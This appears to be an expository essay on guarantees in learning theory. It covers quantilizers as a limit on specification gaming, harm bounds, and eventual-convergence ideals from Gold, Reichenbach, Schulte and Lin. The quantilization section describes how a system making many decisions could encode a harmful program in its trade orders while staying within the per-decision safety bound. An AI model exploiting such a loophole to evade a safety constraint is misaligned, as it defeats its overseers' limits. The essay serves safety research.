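A quantilizer puts a direct cap on $C$. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI alignment. The designer chooses a trusted distribution $D$ over actions, such as the actions a person might take, and a fraction $q$. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and samples from the top fraction $q$ of $D$. This removes the other actions and divides the probability of those that remain by $q$, so no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely. For every cost function $c$ that is never negative,

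$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c]\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[c].$$

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that with $q = 0.01$, a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 100 times that of the trusted distribution $D$. If $D$ causes a disaster once in a million times, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000 times. The factor of 100 is uniform over cost functions, so the designer doesn't have to list in advance what could go wrong. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. If there are 10,000 apples and the quantilizer picks from the top 100, the chance of getting the rotten apple is at most 1 percent, even if that apple looks like the best one.

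No method with the same guarantee achieves higher expected utility than a quantilizer. For a cost function that is positive only for a single action $a$, the guarantee implies that the probability of $a$ is at most $D(a)/q$. A quantilizer maximizes expected utility under this limit by giving actions their maximum probability, in order from highest utility to lowest, until the probabilities add up to 1.

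The designer gives up some performance for this safety. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits performance into the stated utility and a hidden part that the designer left out. If the hidden part is never positive and averages $-k$ under the trusted distribution $D$, the quantilizer's average performance is at least its average stated utility minus $k/q$. If the stated utility is also spread evenly from 0 to 1 under $D$, the top fraction $q$ averages $1-q/2$, so average performance is at least $1-q/2-k/q$.

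| $q$ | Guarantee if $k = 0.001$ | Guarantee if $k = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.499 | 0.40 |
| 0.45 | 0.773 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.940 | −0.05 |
| 0.045 | 0.955 | −1.24 |
| 0.01 | 0.895 | −9.0 |
| 0.001 | about 0 | −99 |

The best $q$ is about 0.045 if $k$ is 0.001 and about 0.45 if $k$ is 0.1, so the designer needs to know how harmful ordinary behavior is. *Embedded Agency* leaves open how to estimate this harm and how much risk to accept. The trusted distribution also has to contain good enough actions. If only one plan in a billion solves a problem, the quantilizer needs a $q$ of about one in a billion to find such a plan reliably, and the guarantee then allows a billion times the usual harm.

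The limit on hidden benefits matters as well. Suppose half of all ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and half have a hidden cost of 1,000. These cancel out on average under the trusted distribution, but a quantilizer may choose only from the costly half. Carey proves that if hidden benefits and costs can both be arbitrarily large, only exact imitation of $D$ has any guarantee. If hidden costs have a limit but hidden benefits don't, either full optimization or exact imitation has a better guarantee than a quantilizer between them.

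Carey also tested the method in three simulated games with flawed rewards. Quantilizers beat full optimizers in all three. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ did much better than imitation in a hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in a driving game and in pinball. Pinball was the only game to which the guarantee applied, and even there it did not strictly cover the tested quantilizers, because they were neural networks that only approximated the ideal distribution.

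If a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ makes ten separate decisions, it can make a particular series of actions $100^{10}$, or $10^{20}$, times as likely. If the costs of the decisions add up, the total expected cost is still at most 100 times the usual one. But some costs depend on the whole series. Suppose a trading system buys or sells one share each minute, and another computer records the orders as 0s and 1s and later runs the record as a program. Random orders would almost never spell out a harmful program, but a system could spell out any program while at most doubling the probability of each order, from 1/2 to 1.

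The designer could instead quantilize the whole series as one decision, which keeps the factor at 100 for every cost function but gives up most of the gain in utility. With 10,000 independent decisions whose utilities follow a bell curve, quantilizing each decision separately at $q = 0.01$ raises the average utility per decision by 2.67 standard deviations, while quantilizing the series as a whole raises it by only about 0.027.

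### Limiting the harm from each failure

Suppose a system handles $N$ queries, its average error in testing was $\varepsilon$, and no failure can do more than $H$ in damage. By the change-of-distribution inequality, the expected damage is at most

$$N\,C\,\varepsilon\,H.$$

With a billion queries, $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, $C = 10$ and at most 100 dollars of damage per failure, the limit is a million dollars.

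The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) poses several research questions about the factors in this product. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda for AISI's Alignment Project, points out that online training, which continues as new data arrives, can reduce the shift between training and use but provides only an average-case regret bound. It also discusses debate methods, in which AI systems argue about an answer so that people can judge it. Some of these methods have proofs that the system is honest in all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases. AISI asks how to keep the error rate at $\varepsilon$ after deployment, which amounts to keeping $C$ close to 1. One idea is to train on the actions a system is considering before it carries any of them out.

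To reduce $H$, AISI asks how to restrict what a system can do in the remaining fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases. It also asks how the largest possible harm depends on an attacker's power. Its examples range from a typo in a hospital discharge note to a hundredfold overdose. In a related proposal about learned rewards, data that can't determine the true reward may still determine lower and upper limits on it, and these could be tight enough to rule out catastrophic actions.

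A system could also decline to answer when unsure. This lowers $\varepsilon$, but it removes the hardest inputs from the training data, so AISI asks for methods that let a system abstain while its overseer still learns as much as possible. Abstention helps little against an attacker who has found one input on which the system answers confidently and wrongly. The attacker can send that input every time, so the error rate rises to 1 and the damage is limited only by $H$ and the number of attempts.

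## What is an eventual guarantee worth if its date is unknown?

The practical value of an eventual guarantee depends largely on whether anyone can tell when the learner has stopped making mistakes.

### Being right and knowing it

In the 1960s, E. Mark Gold studied learners that receive data piece by piece and output a hypothesis after each piece. Such a learner identifies the truth in the limit if, from some point on, it always outputs the true hypothesis. It doesn't need to be able to detect that it has reached that point. Shafer (2021) writes in *Language Identification in the Limit* that this was a popular formal model of learning until PAC learning appeared in the 1980s.

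The reference article *Language identification in the limit* describes two stricter requirements that Gold also considered. In finite identification, the learner must announce after finitely many steps that its answer is correct. In fixed-time identification, it must be right after a number of steps chosen in advance, which amounts to a uniform time bound.

Sequences that switch from 0 to 1 on day $k$, with one hypothesis for each $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, show how these requirements differ. The learner can wait for the first 1 and then announce the day of the switch. This announcement is always correct, so the learner achieves finite identification. It can't achieve fixed-time identification, because the switch can come arbitrarily late.

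Finite identification becomes impossible if we add one more hypothesis, under which the sequence stays 0 forever. A learner can still identify the truth in the limit by answering "never" until it sees a 1 and then naming the day. But if a learner announces after $n$ zeros that the switch will never come, it will make the same announcement when the switch comes on day $n+1$, because it has seen the same $n$ zeros, and it will be wrong. A learner that avoids this error can never make an announcement if the true answer is "never", even if it has given that answer since the first day.

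The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) discusses the same class in the form of a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which emeralds are either green forever or green up to some day and blue afterwards. It quotes William James's remark that "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer. Even with the mistake bounds in Lu's theorem, a learner usually can't tell which mistake was its last.

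Identification in the limit is possible even when no evidence could refute a false answer. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, either all but finitely many swans are white, or all but finitely many are black. Any finite set of observations fits both hypotheses, because the swans of either color could be the exceptions. A learner can succeed by changing its answer whenever more than 70 percent of the swans so far have the other color. Because there are only finitely many exceptions, the true color's share eventually stays above 70 percent, and the learner settles on the right answer.

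There is no limit on how many times a successful learner may have to change its answer here. An adversary can show white swans until the learner answers "white", then black swans until it answers "black", and so on. The learner must switch each time, because all the remaining swans might have the color it is seeing. With the 70 percent rule, each change requires a total sample about 2.3 times as large as at the previous change, so the learner can keep the same answer for longer and longer periods and still be wrong.

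### An insurer that chooses when to start

A useful level of guarantee lies between pointwise and uniform, where the learner can't know the date in advance but can recognize it from the data. *Agnostic insurability of model classes* (Santhanam and Anantharam, 2012) studies this level through an insurance problem.

In each period, a customer suffers a loss, a whole number with no upper limit. The losses are independent draws from one unknown distribution in a known class. The insurer may watch the losses for any finite time before it offers cover, but it must eventually start with probability 1. Once it starts, it can't quit, and it sets a premium before each period and pays the loss in full. A class is insurable if, for every $\eta > 0$, the insurer has a method that keeps its probability of ever going bankrupt below $\eta$, whichever distribution in the class is true.

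This is equivalent to setting a finite upper limit on each coming loss so that the probability of any loss ever exceeding its limit is below $\eta$. An insurer that charges these limits as premiums can pay every loss as long as none exceeds its limit. The failure probability $\eta$ is the same for every distribution, but the starting time and the premiums can depend on the data. Insurability is therefore a statistical counterpart of finite identification, with a small chance of starting too early.

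For example, suppose each loss is equally likely to be any whole number from $m$ to $M$, and the insurer knows neither number. For $\eta = 0.001$, it can watch 11 periods and then always charge twice the largest loss so far. Each loss is at least $M/2$ with probability at least 1/2, so the chance that all 11 are smaller is at most 1 in 2,048. Once a loss of at least $M/2$ has occurred, no later loss can exceed the premium. The same waiting time works for every $m$ and $M$, although no single premium would be enough for every $M$.

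In other insurable classes, the waiting time must also depend on the data. Suppose every loss is either 0 or an unknown positive amount $L$, which occurs with unknown positive probability. The insurer can wait for the first positive loss, which reveals $L$, and then charge $L$ every period. It never goes bankrupt, but if positive losses occur once in a million periods, it waits a million periods on average.

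Adding the single distribution under which every loss is 0 makes this class uninsurable, because the insurer must now start after some number of zeros, say 1,000. Suppose the loss is 0 except for a 1 in 100,000 chance each period of a loss larger than all the money the insurer would have after a million periods of zeros. There is a 99 percent chance that no such loss occurs in the first 1,000 periods. One then almost certainly occurs within the million and bankrupts the insurer. Santhanam and Anantharam use this argument to show that the class of all loss distributions with a finite mean is not insurable. As with the switch on day $k$, the learner must commit itself without evidence because under one hypothesis nothing ever happens.

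Their general condition concerns distributions that are hard to tell apart. Let $J(p,q)$ be a measure of the difference between distributions $p$ and $q$, based on relative entropy, and let $F_q^{-1}(1-\delta)$ be the level that losses under $q$ exceed with probability about $\delta$. A class is insurable if and only if

$$\forall p\ \exists \varepsilon\ \forall \delta\ \exists f\ \forall q:\quad J(p,q)<\varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ F_q^{-1}(1-\delta)\le f,$$

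where $p$ and $q$ are in the class and $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are positive. Santhanam and Anantharam call a distribution $p$ deceptive if it violates this condition, meaning that distributions arbitrarily close to $p$ can produce arbitrarily larger losses with some fixed probability.

The condition requires a uniform limit on a small neighborhood of each distribution, but not on the whole class. Similarly, no single $n$ brings $x^n$ below 0.01 for every $x$ below 1, but $n = 90$ does for every $x$ up to 0.95. Someone who can measure $x$ well enough to know that it is below 0.95 therefore knows that 90 steps are enough.

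The insurer's general method similarly covers the class with a numbered list of neighborhoods, and the insurer starts insuring when the observed frequencies fall well inside one of them. Neighborhoods later in the list require longer samples, which keeps the total chance of picking a wrong one to at most $\eta/2$. In period $n$, the insurer then sets a limit that the loss exceeds with probability at most $\eta/(2n(n+1))$ under every distribution in the neighborhood. These probabilities also sum to at most $\eta/2$. As in structural risk minimization, the order of the list affects how long the insurer waits.

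An insurable class can still require absurdly high premiums. One of the paper's examples is the class of distributions with an entropy of at most $h$ bits in which larger losses are never more likely than smaller ones. The chance of a loss above $M$ is then less than $h/\log_2 M$. With $h = 2$, this bound guarantees a chance below 1 percent only if $M$ is at least $2^{200}$, or about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$. The model also assumes that the customer accepts any premium, however much it changes from one period to the next, which Santhanam and Anantharam list among the unrealistic features of their setting.

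### Intervals that hold at all times

Statisticians have a more common tool for recognizing when an estimate is good enough. A confidence sequence, which Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins introduced in 1967, is a series of intervals, one for each sample size. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every interval in the series contains the true value. An ordinary confidence interval is guaranteed only at a sample size chosen in advance. If the outcomes vary at all, someone who recalculates a standard 95 percent interval after every observation will, with probability 1, eventually get one that excludes the true value.

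A simple confidence sequence follows from Hoeffding's inequality and a weighted union bound. Suppose each outcome is between 0 and 1, the true mean is $\mu$, and the average of the first $n$ outcomes is $\hat\mu_n$. If the interval at sample size $n$ may fail with probability at most $\delta/(n(n+1))$, the total is at most $\delta$, and

$$\Pr\left[\,|\hat\mu_n-\mu|\le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2n(n+1)/\delta)}{2n}}\ \text{ for all } n\,\right]\ge 1-\delta.$$

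The table compares this margin with the one from Hoeffding's inequality for a single sample size, both for $\delta = 0.05$. Ville's inequality gives narrower confidence sequences than this one.

| Observations | Margin at one size chosen in advance | Margin at all sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.254 |
| 10,000 | 0.0136 | 0.0332 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0014 | 0.0040 |

Suppose a user wants to know whether a system's error rate is below 25 percent, and keeps testing until the whole confidence interval is below that level. This takes about 4,100 examples if the true rate is 20 percent, but about 610,000 if it is 24.5 percent. If the rate is exactly 25 percent, there is at least a 95 percent chance that the test never ends. The user doesn't know in advance when the test will end, but can recognize that date when it comes, with at most a 5 percent chance of error whatever the true rate is.

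The method assumes that outcomes stay within known limits and that the expected value of the next outcome is $\mu$, whatever has happened before. The switching sequences violate the second assumption. After 10,000 zeros the interval runs from 0 to 0.033, but the sequence could still switch tomorrow. Some confidence sequences allow the mean to change, but they estimate only the average of the means so far. The limits on outcomes are also needed because, without them, a loss too rare to appear in the sample could be large enough to raise the mean by any amount. A confidence sequence gives a usable date because its assumptions exclude the hypotheses that would make such a date impossible.

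### Reichenbach's defense of induction

Philosophers debated the value of guarantees without dates long before alignment researchers did. David Hume argued in the 18th century that no argument can establish that the future will resemble the past. A deductive argument can't do it, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction, and an argument from past success would be circular. *Convergence to the Truth* (Lin, 2024) recounts Charles Sanders Peirce's 19th-century reply that induction must eventually correct any error it leads to. In 1938, Hans Reichenbach developed a similar defense of induction that accepts Hume's argument.

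Wesley Salmon, in *The Problem of Induction*, explains Reichenbach's defense by comparing induction with crystal gazing. If nature is uniform enough, induction works, while crystal gazing may or may not. If nature is too irregular for induction, crystal gazing must fail too, because a crystal gazer's consistent success would be a regularity that induction could use. Induction therefore succeeds if any method does, and we lose nothing by using it.

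The more precise version concerns frequencies. If $m$ of the first $n$ observations have some property, the inductive rule estimates the long-run frequency as $m/n$. If the observed frequency converges to a limit, the estimates converge to it too, because they are the observed frequencies. But the argument assumes only that a limit exists, and the first $n$ observations don't restrict what it is. Without the further assumptions that a confidence sequence requires, we can't put a margin of error on the estimate, even after a billion observations. *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction* identifies this as the main problem with the argument.

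Salmon objects that even the precise argument has the defect of "equally justifying too wide a variety of rules". Suppose a die has shown a two in one sixth of many tosses. Induction estimates the long-run frequency as 1/6. A counterinductive rule subtracts the observed frequency from 1 and estimates 5/6. Convergence rules out using this rule forever, because if the true limit is 1/4, its estimates approach 3/4. But a method that reasons counterinductively for the first billion tosses and inductively afterwards has the same limit as induction. So does any method that adds a correction to the observed frequency $m/n$, as long as the correction shrinks to zero. For any record of tosses and any number from 0 to 1, some such method gives that number as its estimate.

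Requiring the estimates to fit together helps only a little. If each of the six faces has come up one sixth of the time, the counterinductive estimates add up to 5 instead of 1, so we can reject them at once. But another family of rules, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap studied, estimates the frequency of each face as

$$\frac{m+\lambda/6}{n+\lambda}$$

for some fixed $\lambda \ge 0$. These estimates always add up to 1 and always converge to the right limit. After 500 twos in 1,000 tosses, however, the rule with $\lambda = 0$ gives 0.5, while the rule with $\lambda = 1{,}000{,}000$ gives 0.167. The critics of logical induction make much the same complaint about its criterion, which doesn't restrict the prices on any given day.

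Salmon acknowledges in *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction* that Reichenbach's arguments did not persuade most philosophers. Salmon considered Reichenbach's approach to Hume's problem the most promising one, though not yet an adequate justification of induction.

### Changing one's mind as little as possible

Hilary Putnam, Kevin Kelly, Oliver Schulte and others reply that a good method should do more than converge, for example by changing its answer as few times as possible. In the switching example with the added hypothesis "never", a learner that answers "never" until a 1 appears changes its answer at most once.

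A learner that expects a switch without evidence can do worse. Suppose it sees a zero on the first day and answers that the switch will come on day 3. If days 2 and 3 also bring zeros, it must drop that answer, and it must eventually answer "never" in case the zeros continue forever. An adversary can wait for that answer and then show a 1, which forces a second change. A limit of one change therefore restricts the learner on every day, including the first, because it can't predict a specific switch day while it has seen only zeros.

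The aim also applies to more realistic problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a method for finding conservation laws in particle physics by choosing laws that rule out as many unobserved reactions as possible. With $n$ known particles, the method changes its answer at most $n$ times, and the Standard Model has about 200 particles. Like other uniform bounds on a count, this bound doesn't limit when the last change comes.

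However, a learner can meet this aim by having no opinion for the first billion days. *Means-Ends Epistemology* (Schulte, 2001) therefore combines steady convergence with fast convergence. In the switching example, if the switch never comes, a learner that answers "never" from the start settles on the truth earlier than one that delays this answer, and if the switch does come, it settles no later. Together, the two aims leave only one reasonable answer after each string of zeros.

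This seems to be a successful reply to Salmon for this example, because it determines what the learner should answer today. But it doesn't show how likely today's answer is to be true, or why a person who has to act should care about the number of changes. If each change does little harm and a missed switch is fatal, expecting a switch every day may be the better policy.

The choice of aim also matters a lot. Konstantin Genin and Kelly count only changes from a true answer to a false one, since giving up a false answer is not a failure. By this standard, a learner that answers "the switch will come tomorrow" every day for a billion days and then settles on "never" has a perfect record, because it never gives up a true answer.

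### Lin's ranking of ideals

Lin's *Modes of Convergence to the Truth* (2022) turns this approach into a general principle. We should rank the ways a method can converge, find out which are achievable for a given problem, and require the best methods to meet the highest achievable one, if there is a single highest. Lin combines three standards for where a method converges with three for how it converges.

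The highest standard for where a method converges is every possible world, followed by almost every world on a maximal domain, and then almost every world. A domain is maximal if no other method succeeds in all the same worlds and in others too. The highest standard for how a method converges is perfect monotonicity. The method may suspend judgment, but it never gives a false answer and never gives up a true one. The next standard, stability, allows false answers but requires the method to keep the true answer once it gives it. The lowest standard makes no demand on how the method converges. Convergence in every world with perfect monotonicity is the same as finite identification.

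Lin applies the ranking to the question of whether all ravens are black. In the easy version, we assume that if a nonblack raven exists, we will eventually see one. Finite identification is impossible, for the same reason as in the switching example, but a stable method can converge in every world. One example is the method that answers "yes" until a nonblack raven appears. In the hard version, a nonblack raven may stay hidden forever. No method can converge in every world, because a world with a hidden exception and a world without one can produce the same observations.

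The highest achievable standard in the hard version is stable convergence in almost every world, on a maximal domain. Lin proves that any method that meets this standard must eventually answer "yes" if it never sees a nonblack raven, and must never answer "no" before it sees one.

1. Suppose the method answers "no" after seeing only black ravens.
2. More black ravens could follow, and to converge in almost every world where all ravens are black, the method must answer "yes" after some such continuation.
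3. A nonblack raven could still exist, in which case "no" was true and the method has given it up. It is therefore not stable.

"Almost every" is meant topologically here. Any finite record that fits a hypothesis can be extended to one that rules out all the exceptional worlds. When the exceptions are worlds whose nonblack ravens stay hidden, seeing a nonblack raven rules them out. Lin warns against ignoring a set of worlds merely because it is small in this sense, since each single world is that small too. The result therefore gives no reason to think that hidden exceptions are improbable. It also rests on the value judgment that the ranked ideals are the right ones, and Lin accepts that learning theorists may disagree about the ranking.

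Lin's principle constrains the short run, because it forbids the answer "no" after any number of black ravens, even one. But it allows a method to suspend judgment for the first billion ravens. In the Bayesian version, the probability of "yes" must eventually approach 1, but it could stay just above 1/2 for the first billion.

The constraint also depends on how we phrase the question. If the question is when the first nonblack raven will appear, if ever, the possible answers are the same as in the switching example. A method can answer "the next one" a billion times before it settles on "never" and still converge stably in every world of the easy version. So Lin's ranking forbids a pessimist from saying that some raven isn't black but not from predicting that the next one won't be, while minimizing changes of answer forbids both.

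For some questions, even almost-everywhere convergence is unachievable. Lin's example is the question of whether all ravens are black and, if not, whether all the ravens we will observe are black. "Yes" and "no, but we will never observe the exceptions" are separate answers that fit exactly the same observations, and the ranking provides no guidance in this case.

### What a limit theorem establishes

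A limit theorem proves that a set of demands is consistent. Before the work of Garrabrant and colleagues, it was not obvious that one computable method could have all the properties of a logical inductor. Some attractive demands do conflict, such as computability and the natural rule for the probability of "some number has this property" in the work of Mercier and colleagues. Proving that demands can be met in the limit also shows that the search for a faster method isn't doomed by a contradiction among them.

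Negative results are strongest at this level, because a class with no eventual guarantee can't have a mistake bound or a time bound either. A proof that no uniform bound exists doesn't rule out the weaker guarantees.

Failure to converge also counts against a method when convergence is achievable. In some possible world, the method never settles on the truth, however much evidence it gets, although another method would. For example, if all ravens are black, a sceptic who never generalizes will never conclude that they are. Lin reports that most frequentist statisticians regard consistency as a minimum qualification for any method, meaning that with enough data, its estimate is very probably very close to the truth.

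How much this defect matters depends on how much data the user will have. A method that always estimates a coin's chance of heads as 0.5 is inconsistent, while the observed frequency is a consistent estimate. If the true chance is 0.51, the constant estimate is off by 0.01, and the observed frequency is typically off by about 0.05 after 100 tosses. The observed frequency has a lower average squared error only after about 2,500 tosses. If the true chance is 0.8, the observed frequency is already much more accurate after 100 tosses. To choose between the two estimates, the user needs to know the number of tosses and something about how far from fair the coin might be, in addition to the limit theorem.
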